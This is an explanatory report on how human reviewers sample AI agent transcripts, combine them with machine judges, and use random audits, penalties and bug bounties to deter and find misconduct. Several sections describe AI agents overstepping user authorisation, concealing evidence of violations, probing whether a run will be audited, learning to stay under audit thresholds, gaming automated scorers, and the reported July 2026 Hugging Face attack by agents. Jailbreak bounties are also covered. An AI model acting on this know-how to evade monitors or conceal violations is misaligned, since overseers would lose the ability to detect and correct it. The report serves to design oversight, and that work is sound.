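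The Pinterest simulation shows the same effect on a larger scale. Raising the risk score to the fourth power, so that high scores dominated the draw, made the interval 2.9 times as wide as it was with the plain score. The 10,000 draws then carried about as much information as 100 equally weighted ones. Dobi and colleagues recommend favoring high scores only as much as needed to bring in enough violating content.

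A programme can set a minimum chance of selection for every item by drawing half its sample at random and half by risk. Every item then has at least half the chance it would have in a simple random sample of the same size, and no problem item counts for more than twice as much as it would there. This matters most for problem items that draw little attention, which are the most likely to have low risk scores.

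### Adding machine labels

A monitor can label every transcript in the pool, while people can label only a few. *Prediction-powered inference* combines the two. It starts from the machine's average over the whole pool and adds a correction from the items that people read:

estimate = machine rate in the pool + (human rate in the sample − machine rate in the sample).

Suppose a language-model judge finds that agents oversold their results in 3.0% of all transcripts. People read a random 1,000 and find overselling in 2.4% of them, while the judge marked 3.4% of the same 1,000. The estimate for all transcripts is 3.0 + (2.4 − 3.4) = 2.0%. This is lower than the 2.4% people found because the sample happened to contain a larger share of transcripts the judge marked than the full pool does.

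The correction removes the judge's bias even if the judge is poor, though a poor judge's labels add little. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses that this requires the predictions to be independent of the data used to correct them. If staff tuned the judge's instructions on 100 transcripts, the judge will make unusually few errors on those transcripts, and reusing them for the correction would make the interval too narrow.

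*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that a judge's predictions reduce the number of human labels needed by a fraction of about R², the proportion of the variation in the true answers that the predictions explain. If the predictions explain half the variation, people need to label roughly half as many items.

For behaviour that occurs in 10% of transcripts, a judge with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate has an R² of about 0.46, so it would save nearly half the readings. For rare problems the saving mostly disappears, because R² is then roughly precision multiplied by recall. Across all million transcripts in the running example, the saving is about 14% for the strict setting and under 1% for the broad one. In the unflagged pool, the strict setting saves nothing because it labelled every transcript there as harmless, and the broad setting's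 flags would save about 0.1%. Neyman allocation, which uses the broad setting's flags to decide where to read, did far better.

*Active inference* also uses the machine's predictions to choose what people read. Items that the model scores near 50% are more likely to go to a reader than items it scores near 0% or 100%, and Horvitz–Thompson-type weights correct for the uneven sampling. The model can learn from each label as it arrives. Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) developed a version called *Pro-Active Inference* that picks each item from everything still unread. They compared it with an earlier active method, a closely related method and two simpler ones on eight datasets, one of which is fairly close to the conditions of AI review.

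The dataset contains 142,404 card transactions, of which 223, or about 0.16%, are fraudulent. Each method labelled about 2.5% of the transactions and calculated a 95% interval for the fraud rate. The interval contained the true rate 92% of the time with simple random sampling and with prediction-powered inference on an evenly drawn sample, but only 63% to 82% of the time with the three methods that used the model to guide sampling.

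Wu and colleagues suspect that the cause is the rarity of fraud, made worse by frauds that the model confidently took for honest purchases. The model gave 39 of the 223 frauds a fraud probability below 1%. A sample that happens to contain none of these 39 produces an estimate that is too low and an interval that is too narrow, because the missing frauds would also have shown how much the estimate could vary. This happened even though all three methods spread half of their selection probability evenly over the transactions, so a floor reduces the problem but doesn't cure it. In the running example, the unflagged pool has about an eighth of the base rate, and its readers have a fifth as many readings. They should therefore prefer a simple random or lightly stratified sample and report its limit, even though it is wide.

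### Learning where to read

An organisation usually wants to estimate several rates, such as how often an AI invents facts, acts unsafely or oversells results. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, study how to divide human labels among many such questions when nobody knows in advance where the AI is unreliable. Their method starts with three labels per question, then assigns each further label to the question where it should reduce the total error most for its cost. It estimates that reduction from how much the human answers still vary after the best correction from the AI's predictions. It also adds a bonus for questions with few labels, in case they only look easy.

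On simulated data with 100 questions, the method matched the accuracy of an even split with up to 22.7% fewer human labels. On real data, the reduction was at most 4.5%, because the questions differed less in difficulty than the simulated ones. The real data came from a survey in which about 2,000 people answered 68 multiple-choice questions and a language model tried to predict each person's answers. Neither test involved AI transcripts or rare events.

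Below about 1,650 labels in the survey, or 24 per question, the even split was more accurate. Ye and colleagues trace this mainly to yes-or-no questions. When the first few answers to such a question happened to agree, the method classified the question as easy and assigned it few further labels, although its estimate was still wrong. When a problem is rare, the first few answers nearly always agree. After 24 clean readings from a group of transcripts, the rule of three still allows a problem rate of around 12%, even if the readers miss nothing.

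A programme with a few hundred readings available is therefore better off deciding in advance how to allocate them. One that reads thousands of items a month, on questions where problems are fairly common, could gain something by adjusting the allocation as it goes.

### Two samples from recent research

Small stratified samples are a common way to check a judge. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tested whether coding agents go beyond what their users have authorised. They used a separate language-model judge for each of three kinds of overreach, such as using a colleague's credentials without permission. For each judge, a person who hadn't seen its verdicts checked four runs it had marked as overreach, three it had cleared and three borderline ones. They sampled this way because ten random runs would have contained hardly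 any positive cases for the credentials judge, and they then weighted the results by the size of each group.

Two of the judges agreed with the person on every run the person could decide. The third agreed on seven out of ten, and its weighted precision was 0.55. In all three disagreements, the agent had edited only comments or documents while answering a question. The written instructions counted this as overreach, but the person did not. Lim and Neo kept the judge's stricter reading. Ten transcripts were enough to reveal an ambiguity in the definition of a problem item that thousands of machine labels would not have revealed.

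The sample is far weaker evidence about missed cases. All three judges had a weighted recall of 1.00, but for each judge only three readings came from runs it had clearly cleared. Three clean readings are compatible with a miss rate of up to 63% in that group. This figure uses the exact formula because 3 / n is only accurate for larger samples. Lim and Neo describe the check as a way to detect a badly miscalibrated judge, not as a tight limit on its errors.

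A sample can also be non-random by accident. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, searched about 1.5 million messages to chatbots for abuse and manipulation by users. They used text patterns and an existing content classifier, and at least one of these flagged about 5% of the messages. One of the researchers then read 29 messages that neither had flagged and found mistreatment in four, or 14%.

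If those 29 were typical, the two detectors would have missed nearly 200,000 messages, compared with the roughly 74,000 they flagged. But the researcher had read only the first 29 entries of a list of 300, and all of them came from one part of the dataset. The 14% shows that the detectors miss some messages, but it can't be used to estimate how many. Other checks in the study had similar flaws. A program that gathered examples of chatbots apologising or refusing stopped once it had 4,000, so the sample came from the first 1.9% of the conversations. In another check, the first 22 entries contained more genuine cases than chance would explain (p = 0.005).

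Zeng and colleagues disclose all of this, and note that redrawing the samples for two of the checks would mean throwing away the labels they already had. The mistake is easy to make because taking the first few hundred rows is the quickest way to sample a large file. Agent logs are usually in chronological order, so the first rows may all come from one morning, one customer or one version of the model.

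The remedy is to shuffle the complete list with a random number generator, save the starting number (the seed) so that others can repeat the shuffle, and read from the top. If the readers run out of time after 500 of their 700 transcripts, the 500 are still a random sample. The sample is no longer random if they skip transcripts that take more than ten minutes to read and take the next ones instead. Long transcripts then have no chance of being included, so the limit calculated from the sample doesn't cover them.

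## Using random audits to discourage misconduct

A random reading can prevent a problem that no reader ever sees, if somebody decides against misconduct because a person might check the record. The economics of law enforcement treats that decision as a gamble. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people offend when they expect to gain more from it than from using their time in other ways. For someone who weighs gains and losses in proportion to their size, misconduct does not pay when

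p × d × s > g.

Here g is the gain from the violation, p is the chance that somebody audits it, d is the chance that the audit detects it, and s is everything the violator loses if detected.

If the readers in the running example choose all their transcripts at random, p is 0.2% and d is 0.8. Their product is 0.0016, or one in 625, so the penalty must exceed 625 times the gain. A contractor who makes $20 by inventing a batch of ratings would have to face a penalty of more than $12,500. If flagged transcripts take up most of the readers' time, leaving only 700 random readings, the penalty must be almost 1,800 times the gain.

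Few organisations can fine anybody that much, but a fine is only part of s. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) models a firm that loses a continuing relationship if an audit detects a violation. The firm's net gain from violating is

g − pd(g + f) − δpdV,

where f is the fine, V is the value of the continuing relationship and δ discounts it because it lies in the future. The total penalty s is therefore g + f + δV. A contractor with $15,000 of future work at stake has a reason not to commit the $20 fraud even if there is no fine. A contractor in the last week of a job doesn't.

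How much audits help also depends on how hard it is to act honestly. In an example from *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), an applicant can earn a credential honestly at a cost of 0.6 or fake a report of assets at a cost of 0.2, plus a further 2 if caught. With a 5% chance of detection, faking has an expected cost of 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so the applicant fakes. With a 40% chance, the expected cost is 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential. The two options cost the same at 20%. If contractors invent ratings because the pay doesn't cover the time that honest ratings take, paying them for that time may reduce fraud more cheaply than extra audits would.

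### Violations that the selection rule never reaches

A monitor can make detection much more likely for the violations it flags. At the strict setting, where readers review every flag, the chance of detection is 60% × 80%, or 48%, so a penalty of just over twice the gain is enough. At the broad setting, where they can review only a small random sample of the flags, the chance is about 2.5% and the penalty must be about 39 times the gain. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, reach a similar conclusion about regulators who use AI to monitor firms. They find that partial investment in monitoring can cause congestion instead of deterring violations, and that when people must review each flag, the false-positive rate matters as much as how intensively the regulator monitors.

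The 48% is an average over the problem items that occur now. Somebody who knows what the monitor looks for can choose a violation that it won't flag, and then faces only the 700 random readings. Without those readings, p would be zero and no penalty would be large enough to deter them. Any predictable rule, such as reading the 2,000 highest scores or the first transcripts of each day, has the same weakness, because people can arrange to fall outside the selection. Even a small random draw from the unflagged pool raises p above zero, so a large penalty can deter them.

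If auditors choose what to check based on what the subject reports, the subject can make a check less likely by leaving things out. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) considers a language model that has to state how much each of several factors influenced its answer. Suppose the auditor can check one factor and picks it with probability proportional to its stated weight. Factors with stated weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 have a 60%, 30% and 10% chance of being checked, and a factor with a stated weight of zero is never checked. Understating an influential factor therefore makes a penalty for misreporting it less likely. An organisation that uses its agents' own summaries to decide which transcripts to read rewards the same kind of omission.

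### The inspection game

So far the audit rate has been fixed, but an organisation can change it in response to what people do. Reading transcripts would be a waste of time if everyone complied, but people would gain from violations if nobody read them. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) analyses this kind of contest for an inspector who can examine only a fixed number of items or events. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) sets out the general two-by-two form, which the table below applies to one contractor's transcript. Reading the transcript lowers the organisation's payoff by c, and an undetected violation lowers it by h. Detection lets the organisation undo the harm. Each cell gives the organisation's payoff and then the contractor's.

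| | Contractor complies | Contractor violates |
|---|---|---|
| **Organisation audits** | −c, 0 | −c − (1 − d)h, g − ds |
| **Organisation doesn't audit** | 0, 0 | −h, g |

If ds is larger than g and dh is larger than c, one side always prefers to change its choice. The organisation prefers not to audit a compliant contractor, but without audits the contractor prefers to violate. The organisation then prefers to audit, which makes the contractor prefer to comply again. The only equilibrium is therefore one in which both sides act at random.

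Each side's probability has to leave the other with no preference. The contractor gains g − pds on average from a violation and nothing from complying, so these are equal when

p = g / (ds).

If the contractor violates with probability q, an audit costs c and saves qdh on average, so the organisation has no preference when

q = c / (dh).

Suppose the penalty is 50 times the gain from a violation, reading a transcript takes 10 minutes, and fixing an undetected violation takes 2,500 minutes. The organisation then audits 2.5% of transcripts, and contractors commit violations in 0.5%. In the running example, contractors' tools produce 50,000 transcripts a month, which means 1,250 audits and 250 violations.

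The penalty s does not appear in the formula for q, so doubling it leaves violations at 0.5%, while the equilibrium audit rate falls to 1.25%. Tsebelis (1990) used a game of this type between criminals and the police to argue that, as the paper's title puts it, *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*. The algebra is right, but the result holds only if the enforcer audits less as soon as the penalty rises. An organisation that keeps its audit rate fixed gets the full benefit of a higher penalty, as in Becker's condition.

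### Announcing the audit rate first

The organisation can avoid much of the problem by committing to an audit rate before the contractor acts. In the example, a contractor who believes the organisation will audit slightly more than 2.5% of transcripts does better by complying. Extending Michael Maschler's work from the 1960s, von Stengel proves that an inspector that prefers compliance always does better by committing. The inspector audits at the same rate as before, and the contractor does no worse.

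In the example, with commitment, the organisation spends 208 hours a month on 1,250 readings and has no violations to repair. Without commitment, it expects to spend c / d, or 12.5 minutes, per transcript. That comes to about 10,400 hours a month across the 50,000 transcripts, nearly all of it repair work.

The commitment to random audits is hard to keep because reviewers find no violations when it works. After a few clean months, a manager may see the 208 hours of review as wasted and cut them, and contractors who expect the cut have a reason to start violating again. Von Stengel describes an inspector who uses a roulette wheel to decide whether to inspect, with odds that others can verify. A review programme could publish its audit rate, have someone outside the review team make the draw, and report each month how many transcripts people read. The random seed must stay secret until the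 work is finished, because anyone who has it can work out which transcripts will go unread.

Secrecy also matters when audits come one at a time. Suppose an inspector can make one visit in four weeks, and a contractor plans a single violation, which gains 1 if it succeeds and loses 1 if the inspector catches it. If the contractor can see when the visit happens, the inspector's best plan is to visit with a 20% chance in each of the first three weeks and a 40% chance in the last. The last week gets the highest chance because the contractor can safely commit the violation in any week after the visit. Under this plan, the contractor's expected gain is 0.6. If the contractor can't see the visit, the inspector can give each week an equal chance, which lowers the expected gain to 0.5. An organisation that reviews stored transcripts can keep its audits hidden during the month by selecting the transcripts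 after the month ends, although this delays any repair.

Random timing isn't always best. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) models an agent whose effort affects how often a system slips out of compliance and how soon it recovers, and who can report lapses voluntarily. In this model, inspections on a fixed cycle achieve the most compliance, and the inspector suspends the cycle while the agent is reporting a lapse. The agent's task is more like keeping a logging system in working order than resisting the temptation to fake one batch of ratings.

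### Checking reports that benefit the person making them

In the economist Robert Townsend's 1979 model of *costly state verification*, an entrepreneur knows how much a project earned, but an investor can find out only by paying for an audit. If the investor can't audit at random, the best contract looks like an ordinary loan. The entrepreneur owes a fixed amount, and the investor audits whenever the entrepreneur reports earning too little to pay it.

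This rule works even though it is entirely predictable. An entrepreneur who reports having enough money avoids the audit but has to pay in full, so making that report falsely gains them nothing. By the same logic, a review programme should check claims that excuse or reward the person making them, such as a contractor's claim to have spent ten hours on a task that proved impossible. An agent gives up nothing by saying that nothing went wrong, so that statement shouldn't exempt it from review. Townsend also found that auditing a random subset of the low reports can be cheaper than auditing all of them.

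### Agents that can conceal a violation

In the models above, an audit's chance of detecting a violation is fixed. In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, Gans and Holden (2026) let an AI agent choose how much effort to put into concealment. The company providing the agent sets the penalty, since the company writes the agent's training objective. A training penalty isn't limited by what the offender owns, as a court's fine is.

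They find that rare random audits can make authorised behaviour the best choice for every type of agent if three conditions hold. Evidence of a violation must survive attempts to conceal it, the agent must have no way to learn before acting whether it will be audited, and it must be possible to impose a penalty greater than the loss of the task's reward.

The evidence condition comes from a threshold for each way of breaking the rules. The threshold is the largest ratio the agent can achieve between its net gain and the chance that an audit would still detect the violation after any concealment. Dividing the threshold by the penalty gives the required audit rate. If a violation gains 10 and an audit would still find the evidence half the time, the threshold is 20, and a penalty of 1,000 requires an audit rate of 2%. Suppose instead that the agent can erase all the evidence but loses 4 by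 doing so. It still gains 6 with no risk, so the threshold is infinite, and even auditing every run would not deter it. The provider would have to raise the loss from erasing evidence above 10, reduce the gain from the violation below 4, or keep evidence that the agent can't erase. Gans and Holden add that an agent may lose nothing by concealing evidence when it uses the provider's own resources to do so.

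The agent mustn't learn in advance whether a run will be audited. Suppose a violation gains the agent g, audits occur with probability p, and finding out whether one is coming reduces the agent's payoff by k. If the agent always finds out first and violates only when no audit is coming, its expected gain is (1 − p)g − k. The penalty doesn't appear in this formula because the agent never incurs it. With g at 10 and k at 1, the provider would have to audit at least 90% of runs to remove the gain. Gans and Holden prove that such a minimum audit rate exists and does not fall as the penalty rises. Rare audits backed by large penalties are therefore the most vulnerable to an agent that investigates first.

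The penalty for getting caught matters most when a task has no authorised solution. Suppose success is worth 100, stopping earns nothing, and an agent that gets caught only forfeits the 100. If breaking the rules would produce a successful result and the chance of detection is 90%, an unauthorised attempt is worth 10 on average. Since getting caught leaves the agent no worse off than stopping, the attempt is worth more on average unless detection is certain.

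That comparison changes if the agent gets credit for stopping. In the example, any credit above 10 makes stopping the better choice. When detection is rare, though, credit alone is impractical. At the running example's 0.16% detection rate, the credit would have to exceed 99.84, which is almost the full reward, and the agent would then have little reason to attempt hard tasks it could solve honestly. Combining a moderate credit with a penalty beyond forfeiting the reward is more practical. Without credit, that extra penalty would have to be 624 times the reward, and a credit of 50 would halve it.

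Stronger auditing also gives the agents it doesn't deter more reason to conceal what they do, so the share of them that the provider catches can fall. With invented figures, suppose that 80% of violations leave usable evidence at a 10% audit rate, so audits catch 8% of them. If the provider doubles the audit rate but the remaining violators hide their actions so well that only 30% of violations leave evidence, audits catch 6%. The total number of violations may still have fallen a great deal. Gans and Holden show that each remaining violator can also do more harm to outsiders. A drop in the number of violations found is therefore poor evidence that auditing has worked.

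Gans and Holden apply these conditions to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Most of the tasks that OpenAI's agents discussed on their message board had never been solved by any of the company's models. The scoring gave credit only for a correct answer, and the agents expected at worst to be disqualified, so stopping was never better than an unauthorised attempt. The provider had fixed the scoring method in advance, which made it worth the agents' while to investigate it. Evidence of the main violation did survive, so on this account the failures were in the size of the penalty and the timing of the draw, both of which the provider controlled.

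The results describe an agent that understands the audit rule and picks whatever serves its objective best. Gans and Holden acknowledge that writing down a penalty doesn't necessarily change how an agent ranks its actions. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, assume that nobody knows an AI agent's preferences or all of its abilities, because both emerge from training. If so, an organisation that sets a penalty can't be sure that the agent cares about it.

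### Evidence from audits of people

Contractors usually have income and references to lose, so an announced audit can deter them. Firms that deploy a model risk losing access to it or damaging a long business relationship. Users of a public chatbot are harder to deter, because someone who can open a new account in two minutes loses little when the old one is closed.

In the best-known experiment on audit rates, the economist Benjamin Olken worked with about 600 Indonesian villages that were each about to build a road with public money. The normal chance of a government audit was around 4%. Before construction began, officials told a randomly chosen group of villages that an audit was certain. Independent engineers later estimated what each road should have cost, partly by digging samples from it, and compared that with what the village had reported spending. Olken reported in 2007 that telling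 villages an audit was certain had reduced missing spending by eight percentage points, from a little under 30%.

That is a substantial saving, but it took a 25-fold rise in the audit rate to remove less than a third of the missing money. A village could be sure of an audit without being sure that the auditors would prove theft or that anyone would be punished, so p in Becker's condition had risen to 1 while d and s remained uncertain. The result gives little reason to think that raising the audit rate from 0.2% to 0.4% would noticeably change contractors' behaviour.

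From 2003, Brazil's federal government audited municipalities at a low rate, choosing them by public lottery. Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan compared municipalities that had been audited before with those being audited for the first time. They estimated in 2018 that the earlier audit had reduced later corruption by 8% and raised the chance of subsequent legal action by 20%. The increase in legal action suggests that officials were responding partly to a threat of punishment they had come to believe.

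Tax experiments show that people's response to the threat of an audit depends on their opportunity to cheat. In 1995 the state of Minnesota wrote to 1,724 randomly chosen taxpayers to say that it would closely examine the returns they were about to file. Joel Slemrod, Marsha Blumenthal and Charles Christian found that low- and middle-income taxpayers who got the letter raised their payments relative to a control group, and that the effect was much stronger among those with more opportunity to evade. Among high-income taxpayers, the letter instead led to a sharp fall in reported tax relative to the control group. This may be because people with professional advisers treat an audit as the start of a negotiation.

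A Danish experiment with more than 40,000 taxpayers, published in 2011, separated income that employers and banks also report from income that only the taxpayer reports. Evasion was well under 1% for the first kind and around 40% for the second. Audits and threatening letters increased what people declared the following year, but only for income that they alone reported, because independent records had already prevented most evasion on the rest. For a review programme, this is a reason to fund a second, independent log before funding more human reviews.

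Organisations can also base audit rates on past behaviour. In a well-known model, inspectors place people in one of two groups with different audit rates and fines, and move them between groups according to what audits find. The threat of moving to the stricter group can keep people honest even when audits are infrequent. Cason and Gangadharan (2006) tested this model in a laboratory in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, and found that compliance did not change as sharply as the model predicts. They attribute the difference to people's limited ability to calculate the best choice. A programme that sets its audit rate exactly at the theoretical threshold should therefore expect some people to comply and others not to, so it needs to set the rate somewhat higher.

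### What an audit can do to a model

Audits can affect a model's behaviour if the developer uses the results in training, or if the model infers during a run that somebody may check its work. A penalty imposed after a run doesn't change a model that has finished training, because the next run normally starts from the same model with no memory of the penalty.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, tested random audits during training. They trained a small language model, with under two billion parameters, to get high scores from an automated scorer that it could learn to mislead. On a random share of answers, a more reliable scorer replaced the first and subtracted a fine for any unearned points. The researchers varied the audit rate but adjusted the fine so that the product of the two stayed constant. Becker's simple condition would therefore predict the same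 result each time.

They measured how often independent AI judges preferred the trained model's answers to those it gave before this training. Without audits, the figure was 66.6%. Auditing 2% of answers with a very large fine gave 67.2%, while auditing 20% with a fine a tenth as large gave 71.4%. Across the three audit rates they tried, a tenfold increase in the rate raised the figure by 3.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 6.5. The researchers attribute part of the difference to noise in training, because when large fines are rare, a few fined answers dominate each update to the model. This gives developers a reason, apart from deterrence, to prefer frequent audits with smaller fines during training.

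The same experiment compared random audits with a targeted rule, which checked an answer whenever two automated scorers disagreed by more than a set amount. Per audit, the two approaches improved the model about equally. But the targeted rule was meant to check 5% of answers and checked 8.2%, because the model's answers changed during training. Under the targeted rule, 3.7% more answers fell just below the threshold than a smooth curve would predict, compared with 0.1% more under random audits. The interval for the difference just includes zero, so this is only a first sign that a model can learn to stay under a fixed audit threshold. Nobody has yet repeated the test on a model close to the size of those that companies deploy.

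The other route relies on the AI being unable to tell whether a task is real or a test, a situation that *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* analyses. In a simple version, if a share t of tasks are tests, the AI expects to lose by misbehaving when t × s exceeds (1 − t) × g, where s is the penalty for misconduct in a test and g is the gain from misconduct on a real task. If 5% of tasks are tests, a penalty just over 19 times the gain is enough. The uncertainty may also lead some badly behaved agents to reveal themselves during tests. Neither effect works on a model that can tell tests from real work, so the tests have to look like ordinary tasks.

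Models also differ in how they respond to visible oversight. Anto and Vazquez, in *Oversight is Not Compliance*, had AI agents set prices in a simulated market with two sellers, where the agents tend to drift towards prices above the competitive level. They tried logging the agents' decisions, asking for one revision, and vetoing prices. The veto brought Claude Sonnet 4 to the competitive price, and the request for revision took DeepSeek-Chat V3 below it. GPT-5.4 mini kept its prices too high under all three. An organisation that changes models therefore can't assume that a review policy that restrained the old model will restrain the new one.

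## Paying outsiders to find problems

A *bounty* rewards people for finding problems, unlike a random audit, which is meant to deter people from causing them. The organisation announces what it wants people to look for and how much it will pay. It pays only for reports that turn out to be right, so searchers earn nothing for the time they spend without finding a problem.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives a rough idea of the price. In February 2025 the company challenged the public to get a guarded version of Claude to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on the challenge, and four of them got answers to all eight questions. Anthropic paid only those four, a total of $55,000, or about $15 for each hour of all participants' time.

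A bounty can also buy knowledge that the reviewers lack. In 2021 Twitter released the code of a model that decided how to crop photos, and offered $7,000 in prizes to people who could show how it might cause harm. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, generated pictures of faces, altered them slightly and ran them through the model, which tended to favour faces that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. A reviewer would not have seen a problem in any single cropped photo, because the bias showed only when somebody thought to compare many of them.

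### How the terms steer the search

Twitter's searchers could find something that subtle because they had the code and were free to look for many kinds of problem. Most bounties are narrower. OpenAI's *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program* (2026) covers, among other things, text that hijacks a user's agent, leaks of the company's proprietary information and ways around account bans. It considers other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a discrete fix, so a false figure in a fluent summary would probably not qualify.

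The evidence a programme requires matters as much as its scope. OpenAI requires a hijacking attack to work at least 50% of the time. This spares its staff from chasing reports that nobody can reproduce, but it also excludes an attack that works 5% of the time, which would still hijack about 50 of every 1,000 agents it targeted. Faults that arise without an attacker are even harder to demonstrate. If a fault appears in one run in 2,000, the person who saw it is unlikely to reproduce it. An organisation that keeps full logs can ask for less evidence, such as the account and the time, and look up the transcript itself.

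Rewards usually rise with severity. In 2025, OpenAI's biology programme offered $25,000 for a universal *jailbreak*, a single method of getting past a model's safety rules on a whole set of forbidden questions. OpenAI doubled that reward in July 2026 (*OpenAI Bio Bug Bounty*, 2026). The company's security bounty can now pay far more, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). Large rewards for large harms make sense, but they draw searchers towards dramatic failures. An organisation that wants reports of low-salience problem items could pay a bonus for any valid report of an item that its monitors had not flagged. It can check its own records to see whether an item was flagged. At the strict setting in the running example, the bonus would apply to the 200 problem items that the monitor misses and not to the 300 already in the queue.

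Many programmes pay only the first person to report a problem, which discourages copying but rewards haste. Duplicates are also becoming more common. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, the founder of the data-transfer program curl, attributes them to several people running the same tools. Zorz (2026) reports in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that from 2027 Anthropic will give developers 30 days to fix serious flaws before it publishes them, because AI makes it more likely that somebody else will find the same ones. If 50 people use the same model to search the same target, they may find little more than one of them would, but the organisation still has to read all their reports.

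Searchers also need legal protection, since trying to make a model misbehave can break its terms of use. A company can promise not to sue or ban people who follow the bounty's rules, but it can't make that promise on anyone else's behalf. OpenAI tells people who test its agents' connections to third-party tools to comply with the third parties' terms. Failures like the false Philadelphia tip happen on other people's websites, so such rules keep searchers from testing for many of them.

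### What AI companies' bounties have found

Before its public challenge, Anthropic ran a two-month bounty on a prototype of the same safeguard. The 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to break it for rewards of up to $15,000, and none found a universal jailbreak. The prototype refused too many harmless questions and cost too much to run.

In the public challenge, nobody passed all eight levels during the first five days. All four successes came in the last two days, and Anthropic judged one of them a clearly universal jailbreak. If Anthropic had closed the challenge on the fifth day, it would have reported no successes. The rule of three gives no useful limit here, because the attempts were not a random sample. People learn from their failures, so later attempts can be better than earlier ones. Anthropic announced the prizes on the third day, which makes it impossible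 to separate the effect of the prizes from the effect of time.

Anthropic reports that 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours of testing on the next version of the safeguard produced one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. OpenAI's security bounty rewarded reports of 409 flaws between April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine, or about 12 a month. OpenAI's biology bounties accept only vetted applicants, and its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* puts all prompts and findings under a confidentiality agreement. These restrictions are sensible for methods that could help someone build a weapon, but they leave outsiders unable to judge how much the programme has found.

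These figures are evidence of how hard a safeguard is to break on purpose, but they are almost no help in estimating how often a model goes wrong in ordinary use.

### The cost of checking reports

curl ran a bounty from April 2019 to January 2026. It led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid a little over $100,000, or about $1,150 for each, according to daniel.haxx.se, Stenberg's blog. In earlier years more than 15% of reports had described real vulnerabilities. In 2025, as people began sending in flaws that AI had made up, the share fell below 5%.

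Checking reports was probably a bigger burden than paying the rewards. Stenberg (2025) explains in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* that curl's security team had seven experienced maintainers, and that assessing a report took them from hours to several days. If a report takes t hours to check and a fraction a of reports are valid, the team spends t / a hours checking reports for each valid finding. At four hours a report, a fall in the valid share from 15% to 5% raises that time from 27 hours to 80.

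curl tried milder measures before it gave up on paying. LWN, a news site for open-source developers, recounts that a form asking reporters to declare their use of AI worked for three or four reports, after which people stopped admitting to it. Banned users could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped, but not enough.

The number of reports fell when the bounty ended. On 12 February, Stenberg thought it was too early to draw conclusions, partly because curl had moved to a different reporting platform at the same time. curl returned to the old platform, HackerOne, in March, still without rewards, and the reports came back. After the return, 15% to 16% of reports were confirmed vulnerabilities, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of another of Stenberg's posts. As of October, fabricated reports had been practically gone since spring, according to Stenberg's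 *ignore the slop* (2026). But in one stretch that month, about ten reports arrived each day, according to his weekly letter of 24 October 2026, compared with three or four a week a year earlier.

The recovery in quality may not be due to the end of the rewards, because AI tools improved greatly over the same months. Google's experience is some evidence that payment attracts bad reports. Google still paid for flaws in its open-source software, and *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) reports that it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in that programme on 1 October 2026 because "the vast majority" of a surge of automated submissions were invalid. However, HackerOne's figures for the year before curl's bounty closed showed no meaningful rise in reports at other paying open-source programmes, such as Ruby and Rails. Money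 seems to attract bad reports to some programmes and not others, and Stenberg doesn't know why curl suffered more than most.

Accurate reports can overwhelm a team too. In November 2026 an Anthropic service that scans open-source software sent curl 45 suspected vulnerabilities at once. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026), the maintainers confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three of the others were not bugs, and the last report proposed a change that would have created the flaw it warned about. Stenberg's October slides also quote a security vendor, Contrast Security, on a scan that cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them came to $128,000 of labour. The vendor has an interest in the subject, but even a tenth of that labour would have cost 40 times as much as the scan.

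Suppose the organisation in the running example opens a bounty and receives 60 reports a month, of which three are valid. If each report takes half an hour to check, all 60 take 30 hours, and this finds about 100 times as many problem items per hour as reading the unflagged pool at random. If each report takes four hours, they take 240 of the 333 hours available. The readers then have to give up all 700 of their spare readings and skip more than half of the strict setting's flags, so they recognise about 137 fewer problem items while the reports add three. The organisation should therefore cap the hours it spends on reports and rank each report against the monitor's flags by review value.

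### Deposits, reputation and automatic checks

A report that costs nothing to write is worth sending even if it has a 1% chance of earning $1,000. A refundable deposit changes that calculation. If the reward is R, the deposit is D and the reporter loses D when the report is invalid, sending a report pays only if its chance of being valid exceeds

D / (R + D).

With a $1,000 reward, a $53 deposit deters reports that have less than a 5% chance of earning it. With a $100 reward, the same deposit deters reports with less than a 35% chance, so a flat deposit would discourage reports of minor problems most. Stenberg considered a related idea, charging an entry fee, and rejected it when the bounty closed. International payments and refunds create extra work, and a fee would keep out some people who had found real flaws. A deposit has the same drawbacks.

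Another option is to read reports only from people with a good record. A message on curl's mailing list (2025) proposed this, predicting that it would not reduce submissions much but would save a lot of investigation time. *curl security moves again* (2026) lists rate limits and a minimum account age among the features the project wants in a reporting system. Such rules also shut out people who have only one thing to report. A police clerk who finds a false tip from an AI has no reputation on a bug-hunting site, so people whom a system has harmed need a separate route without these rules. Limiting how many reports one person can have open is gentler and encourages people to send their best one first. curl has set such a limit for proposed code changes, at two per contributor.

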